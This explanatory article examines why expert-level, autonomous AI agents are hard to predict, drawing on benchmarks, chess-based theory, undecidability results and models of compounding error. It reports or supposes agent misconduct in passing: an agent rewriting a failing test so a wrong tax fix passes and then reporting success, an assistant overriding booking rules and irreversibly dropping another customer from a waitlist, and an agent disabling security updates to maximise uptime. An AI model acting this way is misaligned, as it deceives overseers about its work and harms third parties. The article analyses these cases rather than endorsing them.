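# Unpredictability in the deployment of expert-level and autonomous AI systems

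## What expert-level, autonomous and unpredictable mean

Unpredictability in AI deployment is the difficulty of knowing beforehand what an AI system will do once people use it. All complicated software sometimes surprises its makers, but two developments have made the subject more pressing for AI. AI models, the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT, now match or beat human specialists on some tasks. Companies also connect these models to tools and let them work through many steps without a person approving each one. Some researchers and official bodies argue that this combination makes the behavior of deployed systems hard to predict in a way that ordinary software's is not. Programmers write a payroll system's rules line by line and can look up why it paid someone too much, whereas a language model learns from enormous amounts of text and nobody writes down its rules.

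The argument's strength depends a good deal on what its terms mean. "Expert-level" is the most ambiguous, because people use it for several quite different measurements.

### Expert-level performance

A system performs at expert level when it does a defined task at least as well as qualified human specialists do. Headlines tend to omit the comparison with specialists, and sometimes the specific task as well.

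The easiest evidence to gather comes from exam-style tests, in which a model answers fixed questions with known answers. Scores on these tests have risen quickly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly established in 2025, reports in its *Preliminary Report* that the best models answer about 95% of the questions on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, up from 36% in 2023. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be difficult for general-purpose models, scores rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Such scores show how models compare with experts only if experts have taken the same test. The panel also cautions that a model may have memorised published answers during training, and that a test no longer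 separates the strong models once they all score close to 100%.

Comparing models with specialists on the same work costs far more. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did this for one skill, which they call experimental research taste. It is the ability to choose experiments and draw conclusions from the results, given a fixed research problem. They built eight tasks from AI research, including selecting training data and modelling human preferences. They recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to the tasks, paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours, and had at least two people attempt each task. The best human attempt on each task became the expert baseline.

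Jaffe and Sherburn split the work to keep programming skill from affecting the result. The participant, human or model, only describes experiments. A separate AI agent, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 (a chip that AI developers use to train models) and reports the results. The agent isn't told whether a person or a model is giving the instructions. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

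They then score the attempt in two ways. The compute multiplier compares how much chip time each side needed to reach the same result. If the expert needs all 40 hours to reach a score and the model gets there in 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. The performance multiplier ignores time and compares final results, on a scale where a deliberately naive solution counts as 0 and the expert's as 1:

$$s = \frac{y_{\text{model}} - y_{\text{naive}}}{y_{\text{expert}} - y_{\text{naive}}}$$

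The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.3 at roughly one thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. Its 95% confidence interval, from 1.15 to 4.37, is decent evidence that it beat the baseline but weak evidence of by how much. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, scored 1.68 on the seven tasks it would attempt, but the lower bound of its interval is 0.76, so it may not have beaten the experts. The two multipliers have also grown at different rates. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023.

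Both Anthropic models refused one of the eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn treat a refusal as missing data, which is reasonable for measuring taste. Scoring everyone on the other seven tasks changes Opus 5.5's result only slightly, to 2.25. But a manager who needed the eighth task done would count the refusal as a failure. Jaffe and Sherburn also note that they chose tasks with quick feedback and easily verified results, and that the multiplier holds only relative to these tasks, this budget and these experts.

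AI agents have done worse at open-ended work, where no scoring program can grade an attempt. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes one test of such work by a Princeton team and co-authors from the UK's AI Security Institute. The team asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers to write down their main research questions, then gave AI agents those questions, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing credit. The same researchers reviewed the two papers the agents produced and rejected both. According to the team, which spent over a hundred hours on the logs, the agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then abandoned them based on poor or synthetic data. Both runs ended with more than half the budget for model use unspent.

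The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Still, the result is more consistent with TasteVal than it looks, because the tasks differed. A TasteVal participant starts with a fixed problem and gets a score whenever an experiment yields a solution, whereas the Princeton agents had to judge for themselves whether an idea was worth pursuing.

A system that is "expert-level in some domains" therefore has limits, and users have to know where they are. The limits of human specialists are usually easy to guess. A client who has watched an accountant handle a merger can assume she can add up an invoice. This kind of inference fails often enough with AI systems that researchers have a name, "jagged capability", for solving very hard tasks while failing at some easy ones.

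### Agents and autonomy

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. It can run code, send an email or make a payment itself, whereas a chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, notes that agents pursue loosely specified goals, make long-term plans, and sometimes start other agents to handle parts of a job.

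Autonomy is the degree to which a system plans and acts without a person directing or approving each step. A hypothetical example shows the effect of giving a system more or less autonomy. A small online shop is charging some customers the wrong sales tax, and its developer asks an agent to fix the error.

At first, the agent needs her approval for every step. It asks to open the file that calculates tax, and she agrees. It proposes changing four lines, which she reads and approves. It runs the shop's automatic tests, and one fails because the new code gives a different figure for children's clothes. The agent proposes editing the test to match the new figure. She refuses because children's clothes do carry a different rate and the test was right. The agent corrects the calculation and the tests pass, after she has spent an hour on the task.

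Now suppose she gives the same agent the same request and goes to lunch. It opens the file, makes the change, rewrites the test that fails, and publishes the new version to the live site once all the tests pass. She comes back to a short message that the fault is gone and all tests pass. The shop undercharges tax on children's clothes until its accountant notices months later. The agent had proposed every one of these steps under supervision, but this time nobody was there to refuse them.

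Most real arrangements fall between these. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as deleting critical records. They want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that having a human review every step does not automatically improve outcomes, and prefers to place reviewers where uncertainty is high or where no automatic check exists yet.

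A common measure of how much an agent can do alone is its time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person would need. The research organisation METR publishes the best-known series of time horizons, based mostly on software work. At the 50% rate, an agent with a four-hour time horizon fails half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person four hours. The agent itself may take more or less time than that, and the figure does not mean that anyone can confidently leave it alone for four hours. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI estimates that time horizons for certain software tasks double every four to seven months.

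OpenAI's agents have improved quickly but unevenly at finishing research tasks unaided, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (November 2026). Their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If success falls steadily as tasks get longer, the 50% time horizon for this work was a little over two hours in October. Both the success rates and the human times are OpenAI's own estimates.

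The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users. A researcher who has watched an agent monitor training runs for a month has therefore learned very little about whether to let it work on the serving code. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates for broader categories from the same data: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It also notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

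### Unpredictable to whom, and about what

Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" They apply it to both correct and incorrect outcomes. They count an outcome as predictable only if someone could have foreseen it at the time of deployment; being able to explain it afterwards is not enough. They argue that even a system with no design errors may produce formally correct results that nobody wanted. Unpredictability therefore differs from both malfunction and harm. For example, a diagnostic program that correctly names a disease the doctor had never considered was unpredictable to that doctor.

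Unpredictability is best understood as a relation between a system, an observer and a question. An engineer with logs from ten thousand runs can foresee things that a first-time user of the same system cannot. Predictability depends equally on the question. OpenAI's staff may have a fair idea of what share of next week's two-to-four-hour tasks their agents will finish, but no idea whether a particular task will be among them. Insurers operate comfortably with the same kind of uncertainty, knowing roughly how many houses will burn down this year but not which ones.

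*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) similarly defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate key indicators, such as performance and safety, and attributes these indicators to interactions between tasks, systems and users. It applies this definition at scales from one user's query to the state of the whole field several years ahead.

For someone about to deploy an agent, "what will it do?" breaks up into four narrower questions, and each has its own evidence.

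Capability unpredictability means not knowing beforehand which tasks a system can do. For example, a family's AI assistant might plan three weeks of trains and hotels across four countries without a mistake, then book the taxi to the airport for the wrong day. Its success at the harder task would not have helped the family predict its failure at the easier one.

Method unpredictability means not knowing which steps a system will take, even when its goal is known. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a case that ABC News had reported, in which an AI assistant set out to reserve gym classes for its user. It altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it.

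Run-to-run unpredictability means not knowing whether the same system, given the same task again, will behave the same way. For example, a shop manager might paste a customer's complaint into an assistant on Monday and be told to refund the money, while a colleague who pastes in the same complaint on Tuesday is told to refuse. One source of this unpredictability is deliberate, since language models usually choose their words partly at random.

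Rare-act unpredictability is not knowing whether or when a system will do something severe that it almost never does. An assistant files an office's email correctly every working day for two years and then, one morning, deletes the archive. Ordinary testing is poorly suited to finding such acts. If an agent does something disastrous once in 100,000 runs, a trial of 1,000 runs has about a 1% chance of catching it:

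$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{1000} \approx 0.01$$

A service that handles a million runs a day should expect about ten cases daily.

A system can be unpredictable in one of these ways but not in another. An agent could take the same unforeseen shortcut on every run, which would be repeatable but would still surprise the first person to see it. Another agent might work differently on each run and always finish the job. Consistency across runs is therefore weak evidence that a system will avoid rare disasters or that people can predict its methods.

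### The argument and who makes it

With these terms in hand, the argument for special concern is short.

1. People foresee and check work by knowing how it ought to go. Where a system's expertise exceeds its supervisor's, both the foresight and the checking get weaker.
2. Approval steps let a person catch a surprise before it takes effect. Autonomy removes them.
3. Systems that are more expert than their supervisors and act without approval will therefore produce surprises that reach the world.

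The first premise is strongest for work whose quality only an expert can judge, and much weaker where checking the work is easier than doing it. A supervisor who could never have designed a winning TasteVal experiment can still read the final score, and a computer can verify a formal proof that the person reading it could not have found. A supervisor who can't predict how an agent will do a task may also still be able to check its work. The developer in the tax example might have had no idea how the agent would go about the repair, but she still recognised a bad edit.

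Approval in the second premise means actually checking the action. Someone who clicks "yes" two hundred times a day catches few problems, so removing that person makes little difference. People can also limit the damage without watching every step. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents the fewest permissions they need, isolating them from other systems, and favouring reversible actions.

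There is also a gap before the conclusion. Let *N* be the number of actions a system takes, *p* the chance that any one of them is a surprise, and *c* the share of surprises that somebody catches in time. The number that reach the world is then roughly

$$N \times p \times (1 - c)$$

Expertise beyond the supervisor's lowers *c*. Autonomy also lowers *c*, and it raises *N* because no one has to keep up with the system. But a more skilled system may make fewer blunders, which would lower *p*. How these effects balance can't be derived from the premises and has to be observed. The product also gives every surprise equal weight, although a deleted archive is worse than a harmless detour.

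The Five Eyes agencies have still made a version of the argument. They write that complex models interacting with real-world systems can behave in ways their creators did not foresee, which makes it hard to assess the security risks fully before deployment. Agents may combine tools in unexpected sequences and turn small errors into large ones. In one of the agencies' examples, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require restarts. The agencies conclude that as organisations give agents more authority, the combined risks become "increasingly difficult to predict, observe and contain". They advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and assuming that agents may behave unexpectedly. Their argument is based on how such systems are built and on hypothetical scenarios, several of which involve a malicious attacker, and they do not measure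 how often agents go wrong without one. The gym booking is a real but minor case of the kind they describe.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls agents a "step change" for governance. Existing institutions developed to oversee static models and software with a person in the loop, and they do not fit systems that can cause harm with no identifiable person involved. The panel finds "no scientific guarantees" that agents will not violate their instructions. That finding does not establish how often agents disobey, since a system that disobeyed once in a billion runs would also lack a guarantee, but the panel does report growing evidence of violations. It is also concerned that pre-release test results fail to predict usefulness or risk in real use, a problem others call the evaluation gap. The report represents a broad consensus among the panel's members, who did not have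 to endorse every point.

Critics, including those who regard AI as a normal technology, dispute the word "new". The Five Eyes agencies partly support them. Although these agencies tell organisations to expect surprises, they also insist that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems, whose security belongs inside established frameworks and not in a separate discipline. Taddeo and colleagues were already writing about the predictability problem in 2022, and their proposed remedy adapts an older principle of risk management, which is to keep risk as low as reasonably practical and tolerate less of it the more the system's decisions matter. They thought this remedy useful but not sufficient on its own.

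## Theory: why the moves of a more capable agent cannot be foreseen

People expected surprises from highly capable machines long before anyone had built one. Their reasoning is mostly about method unpredictability, and it starts from the idea that anyone who could foresee every move of a better player would already play that well. This idea is sound, but some of the conclusions people have drawn from it go further than it supports.

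### From checkers to the singularity

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued against the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people did not put into it. His counterexample was a checkers program that learned from its own games. The simplest game programs of the time scored each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as pieces won and mobility, then played the move with the highest score. The learning program also paused periodically to review past games and changed its weights to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it, sometimes with tactics nobody had foreseen, though it was still clumsy in the endgame.

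Wiener accepted that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he worried that this understanding could come only after the machine had finished its task. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine can cause this kind of harm by acting faster than its owner can understand it, even if it is no more intelligent than the owner.

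Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. Authors can't work out what characters much cleverer than themselves would do. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) extended this idea to history as a whole. He argued that the creation of superhuman intelligence would be a point "where our models must be discarded", and that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

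The claim that nobody can know anything about a world with superintelligence goes much further than saying that nobody can predict the next move in a game, and several people objected to it in *comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998). The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that if it were true, nobody would have a reason to steer towards a good version of that world. He thought the outcome might be predictable in some detail, because a superintelligence would be powerful enough to make the world fit its values, and those would be its creators' values unless somebody had made a serious mistake. He added that knowing its values may not be enough to predict much about the outcome, since it could be hard to compute, for example, which arrangement of matter would contain the most pleasure.

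The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that calling an event predictable only means giving the possible futures unequal probabilities. Before the 1996 US presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified a very high probability. Nielsen also thought that people could rule out some futures without knowing anything about the technology involved. Physics makes it very likely that no machine will ever send signals faster than light, and mathematicians have proved that certain computing problems have no efficient solution. The economist Robin Hanson also saw no point beyond which prediction becomes impossible, just the usual "fog of possibilities".

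Vinge's position was milder than his metaphor. In a reply that Hanson passed on to a mailing list, Vinge claimed only that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances, and said that he liked speculation about what would follow (Hanson, 1998, *Singularity*).

### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put the idea in a more exact form, usually with chess as the example. Anyone who could always predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers were much weaker players than Kasparov, so in building a program that could beat him, they gave up the ability to foresee its moves.

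The article *Vinge's Principle* on Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed, states as a general rule that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Anyone who builds or deploys an agent more capable than themselves therefore has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the agent will do.

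An observer who can't foresee a capable agent's moves may still know the outcome. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he confidently predicts that they will arrive. He would make the same prediction if the friend lived across town and every turn were different. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* gives this state of mind its name. As an agent becomes more capable, an observer becomes less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the result.

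Not knowing what an expert will do is different from not knowing how dice will fall. To bring out the difference, the article invents an opponent called RandomBlue. On every turn an observer writes down a probability for each move that Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue then picks its move at random using those probabilities. For any move *m* in a given position,

$$P(\text{Deep Blue plays } m) = P(\text{RandomBlue plays } m)$$

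as far as the observer can tell. But the observer should expect very different results:

$$P(\text{Deep Blue wins}) > P(\text{RandomBlue wins})$$

A small example shows how an observer can predict the winner without being able to predict the moves. Suppose a game is decided by ten positions, each with three plausible moves, only one of which is good. The observer can't tell which, so they give each move a probability of one third. Deep Blue always finds the good move, while RandomBlue finds it one time in three and has a (1/3)¹⁰ chance, or about 1 in 59,000, of finding all ten. The observer's forecasts of individual moves are equally accurate for both players. If two copies of RandomBlue played each other, the observer could predict neither the moves nor the winner.

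A surprising move also has opposite implications in the two cases. When Deep Blue makes a move that the observer thought very unlikely, the observer should conclude that the program has found something they missed, and that the game is going worse than it looked. When RandomBlue makes such a move, it has probably picked a bad one by chance. This makes it hard to supervise a system with jagged capability, which may play like Deep Blue on one task and like RandomBlue on the next. The supervisor can't tell whether an odd step in an agent's work is a clever shortcut or a blunder from its oddness alone.

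A reader who commented on Yudkowsky's post saw nothing strange in unpredictable actions leading to predictable results. A thermostat set to 20°C keeps a room at 20°C, but nobody can predict when it will switch the heating on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. A system can produce predictable results without much intelligence, as long as it keeps correcting towards a fixed target. Intelligence widens the range of obstacles it can correct for.

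A system does not have to be smarter than people to surprise them. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, uses the term for an agent whose possible strategies an observer cannot all hold in mind. Superior intelligence is the classic cause, but a less competent system may also be uncontainable if it searches among options that people find hard to think about. Small, closed domains are an exception. For example, anyone who knows basic tic-tac-toe strategy can draw against a perfect player.

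The same agent can be containable in one setting and not in another. A novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. Operators of AI agents rely on Nielsen's method of exclusion in the same way when they withhold a password or a payment card. The exclusion is only as reliable as the operator's knowledge of the other routes the agent could take. Yudkowsky describes a strong form of uncontainability, in which an agent wins by using facts that observers don't have. For example, people in the eleventh century would have understood cooling a house with river water, but would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution.

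### Yampolskiy's proof

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns the chess argument into a proof by contradiction about superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. It defines unpredictability as the inability to "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions a system will take, even when its final goals are known.

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
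2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Someone who makes the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition no person is that smart, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

Step 2 works only if the person predicts without help. If nothing in the program is random, someone could run a second copy of Deep Blue from the same position and read off its move. This would predict the move perfectly without making the person any better at chess. A reader of the Arbital article on Vinge's principle made a similar point about working through the program's calculations on paper, while admitting that it would take impossibly long. The article restricts its claim to prediction "without machine aid", and Yampolskiy's proof needs the same restriction.

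Step 3 of the proof requires the person to match the system on every decision, or nearly every one, so the proof doesn't rule out partial success at prediction. A beginner can often tell that Deep Blue is about to recapture a queen, but that isn't enough to beat Kasparov. Even an excellent forecaster who guessed each move correctly 60% of the time would predict all 40 moves of a game only about once in 750 million games.

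The proof therefore leaves a good deal of room for statistical prediction, including prediction with machine help. For example, *Time and Difficulty* (Regan, 2024) describes a model that uses ratings from strong chess programs to assign a probability to every legal move in a position.

Yampolskiy concedes that unpredictability does not make better-than-random statistical analysis impossible, and that people can typically predict a system's overall behavior without knowing the intermediate steps. A narrow result still holds: no unaided person can exactly and reliably foresee all the decisions of a system that is smarter than every person.

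He goes further and concludes that unpredictability will forever make "100% safe AI" impossible. That would follow only if safety required foreseeing every action. Chess programs suggest that it doesn't, since almost no one who plays them can foresee their moves, yet they have never hurt anyone. The definition also fits current systems poorly. Claude Opus 5.5 outdid the expert baseline at choosing experiments, but no current model is smarter than every person at everything. For such systems, the argument applies only to the particular skills at which they outperform people.

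### Theorems about every program

Yampolskiy also cites two older results from computer science, which seem to reach the same conclusion without assuming that the system is smart.

No checking program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. This result is known as the undecidability of the halting problem. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "loops forever", so the checker would be wrong either way. Rice's theorem, proved by the mathematician Henry Rice in 1953, extends this result to any question about what programs compute, such as "Will it ever output this sentence?", as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

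No general procedure seems able to determine whether an AI will ever harm anyone. Alfonseca and colleagues argued this in 2021, as Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recount in an essay for Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest. They imagined an AI that runs an arbitrary program and starts hurting people if that program stops. A checker that could judge the safety of every AI would therefore have to determine whether any given program stops. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve, so such a checker can't exist.

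Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are pessimistic about predicting AI, but they recognize that undecidability alone doesn't show that an AI system is unpredictable. No method can decide for every program whether it will always behave like a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators. The theorem rules out a single checker that works on all programs, but not one that works on a particular program or on a large class of programs written with checking in mind.

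One objection is that a sufficiently general AI system, unlike a calculator, can run any program, so nobody can strictly prove it safe. This has some force for agents that write and execute code all day. But an operator can guarantee that every run ends by cutting it off after an hour, and can run the code on an isolated machine, which limits the damage it can do whatever it computes.

Their own argument concerns single systems. They say that an intelligent agent can't be certain how it will decide until it has weighed the reasons. Any usable method for predicting the agent would have to be simpler than the agent, so the agent could apply the method to itself and know its decision beforehand. Since it can't know that, the method can't exist. They defend the first premise as plausible but don't prove it, and they accept that the argument doesn't rule out merely probable predictions. For example,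 people regularly predict with some confidence that they won't have ice cream for dinner, without thinking the matter through.

The other result Yampolskiy cites is computational irreducibility, an idea from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. If a coin is turned over every minute, anyone can work out which face it will show after 100 minutes without going through each turn. Wolfram argued that many processes have no such shortcut, so the only way to learn what they will do is to run them. His standard examples are cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change colour step by step according to a simple rule about their neighbours. For some rules, finding the pattern after a million steps takes a million steps of work.

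But a shortcut may exist for someone who wants less detail. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2003) built coarser versions of cellular automata from every class in Wolfram's classification. These versions reproduce the large-scale behavior and ignore the small-scale detail. The method worked even for irreducible automata, including at least one that can carry out any computation a computer can and is therefore subject to the halting problem. In a follow-up, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they stress that in practice people only want coarse information.

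Coarse predictions are often enough, as when a manager plans around the share of tasks that agents will finish. But the result on coarse prediction comes from toy systems, and it doesn't guarantee that a coarse description will keep the details people care about. Coarse prediction therefore helps least with rare acts, as with an office assistant that looks excellent in nearly every summary of its behavior but one day deletes the archive.

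### The goal has to be known

The reassuring half of Vingean uncertainty is that results become more predictable as agents become more capable. *Belief in Intelligence* states that this depends on what the observer knows about the agent. A passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport must know that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough to manage it, and knows the city. If the friend has misheard and thinks the flight leaves from the other airport, the friend's skill makes it more certain that they will arrive at the wrong one.

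Deep Blue's programmers had no such worry, because they had specified what counted as winning. In 1960 Wiener saw that this approach can fail, and gave the example of a machine trained on war games to decide when to launch weapons. If the rules for scoring the games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Bostrom's optimism has the same weakness, because it assumes that nobody makes a serious mistake, and avoiding such mistakes is the whole difficulty.

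Even the people who train a learning system may not know what goal it has learned. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of a robot trained to find a red square in a maze. It gets good at this, and its makers conclude that it has learned to look for red squares. When it is released into the world with a pot of red paint, it starts painting the ground, because it had learned to prefer red floors. Its behavior in the maze was consistent with both goals.

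One argument extends this problem to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems whose values agree with people's. To know that a system is aligned, someone has to predict what kinds of outcome it will tend to bring about. Appealing to the system's goal, as one can with a chess program, doesn't avoid the need for prediction. If "goal" means what the system tends to do, then knowing the goal is the same as predicting the behavior. If the goal is something the system picked up in training, people have to find out what it is, mostly by predicting and watching behavior. Goals written directly into the system would solve the problem, but the most capable systems don't work that way. Alignment therefore depends on prediction, which, on this argument, may be impossible.

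The best reply to that conclusion is that confidence in a system's alignment does require prediction, but only coarse, probabilistic prediction, which no impossibility argument so far rules out. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that nobody needs to predict each output. They also grant that a reliable way of specifying a system's goals would come close to solving the prediction problem, so progress on alignment would make systems more predictable, and better prediction can in turn help with alignment.

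They answer first that when the stakes are existential, a probable prediction is acceptable only with a proven margin of error, which nobody knows how to supply. This demand is fair for a system that could end human life but excessive for an agent that books hotels. Second, they cite a theorem from cybernetics that a good controller must contain a model of the thing it controls, and infer that a controller for a very intelligent system would be just as complex and dangerous. That inference seems too strong, because useful control can require much less than a full copy of the system. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room comfortable with no model of the weather.

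Even when an agent competently pursues a known goal, its actions may cause harm along the way. In chess, only the result matters, and the rules make every available move harmless. Outside chess, as Yampolskiy notes, most paths to a desirable state have bad side effects. For example, the assistant that altered a gym's booking system was pursuing the goal its user had given it.

### When checking replaces foresight

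Sometimes nobody needs to foresee an AI system's method, because a machine can check the result. Mathematical proof is the clearest case. If an AI system proves a famous conjecture using a construction that surprises even specialists who have worked on the problem for years, a machine can still check the proof.

A surprising proof does no harm if the system also writes it out for Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Lean applies the same rules to familiar and new arguments. People still have to confirm that the formal statement in Lean means the same as the conjecture, but reading a statement is far easier than finding its proof.

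Unpredictability is easy to accept in this case because a reliable check exists, covers everything people want from the result, and takes place before the result has any effect. Few of the jobs companies give to agents meet all three conditions. Scheduling staff comes fairly close. A short program can confirm that every shift is covered and nobody works two at once, and how the agent arrived at the timetable doesn't matter. But this check doesn't cover everything people want, because a timetable can obey every written rule and still give one nurse all the weekend nights.

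Software is harder to check reliably because tests cover only what somebody thought to test. The agent that repaired the shop's sales tax code passed its tests by rewriting the one that failed. A check protects people only if the agent can't change it. Advice, negotiation and open-ended research have no adequate automatic checks, so they depend on human reviewers, who may have less expertise than the system.

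Other tasks, such as sending an email or making a payment, take effect at once, so a later check can find a mistake but not undo it. A program could easily have confirmed that the gym assistant had reserved its user's classes, but by then another customer had already lost a place on the waiting list.

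## Theory: what long chains of unsupervised action do to prediction

The chess argument concerns an agent that is more skilled than its observer, but long tasks make even a less skilled agent harder to predict. An agent that works for hours without approval may take hundreds of steps. Its errors can accumulate, its early actions change the situations it meets later, and other agents may react to what it does.

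### Compounding

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, every step has to be right, and success at one step has no bearing on the next. Its chance of completing 100 steps is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

The same arithmetic rewards small improvements. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange it to give the number of steps that an agent with accuracy *p* per step can complete at a success rate *s*:

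$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At 99% accuracy, the agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693.

Compounding makes failure more likely, but it doesn't necessarily make the outcome harder to predict. The 99% agent's failure over 1,000 steps is easy to predict because it is almost certain. Its success is most uncertain at around 69 steps. At any length, it is hard to predict where the first error will occur, and therefore what state the agent will leave things in.

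Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so the philosopher Toby Ord measured them by the time a person would need. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing, or hazard, during each minute of human working time. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, and the 50% time horizon *H* is the half-life. On a task of length *t*,

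$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/H}$$

An agent with a 16-hour time horizon would complete a four-hour task 84% of the time, since 2^(−4/16) is about 0.84. It would reach 99% only on tasks under about 14 minutes. The model also explains why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two days' work in a row. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

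The model fitted METR's data fairly well, but it predicts that an agent's 80% time horizon will be about a third of its 50% horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the 80% horizons at a quarter to a sixth. In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him that a curve with one more parameter was better:

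$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-(t/H)^k}$$

When *k* is 1, this is the old model. Hamilton's estimates of *k* for AI agents cluster around 0.6, which Ord took to mean that the hazard falls as a task goes on. At 0.6, the 16-hour agent completes a four-hour task 74% of the time and reaches 99% only on tasks of under a minute. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

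The hazard may only seem to decline because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent's half-life is 16 hours on half of its tasks and one hour on the rest. It then completes 45% of four-hour tasks, nearly all of them from the easier group. A single constant hazard would predict 20% success at eight hours, but the agent succeeds 36% of the time because it still completes most of the easier tasks. The hazard seems to fall although it is constant on every task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like METR's can't rule out even a hazard that rises during each task.

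If an agent runs each task twice and both runs succeed almost as often as a single run does, the agent can either do a task or it can't, and luck matters little. By comparing these rates, Zhao found no evidence of a declining hazard for any model, and some evidence of a rising one for the five strongest models in METR's older data. In newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The result also rests on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and it could mean only that difficulty for an agent grows faster than human working time. Nobody yet knows whether an agent six hours into a job is safer or riskier than one that has just started.

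### Errors that agents repair and errors that spread

Agents fix some of their mistakes. According to *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), 36.9% of successful runs by research agents contained at least one error. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), Rahman, Kim and colleagues had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 agent runs. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake.

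Whether agents recovered from mistakes depended heavily on the feedback they got from their environment. Coding agents overlooked their own mistakes 76% of the time but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests and error messages led them to correct their work. Agents operating a computer terminal usually noticed their mistakes, but they got less useful feedback and solved only 19%. An agent's record on well-tested code is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform where it gets no feedback on its errors.

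Errors also come in clusters. In the software runs, a step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. If only the previous step matters, these rates imply that about 4.8% of all steps are wrong. If errors were independent at that rate, 25% of 28-step runs would have no errors. With clustering, 43% have none, and the remaining runs contain more errors on average than they would if errors were independent.

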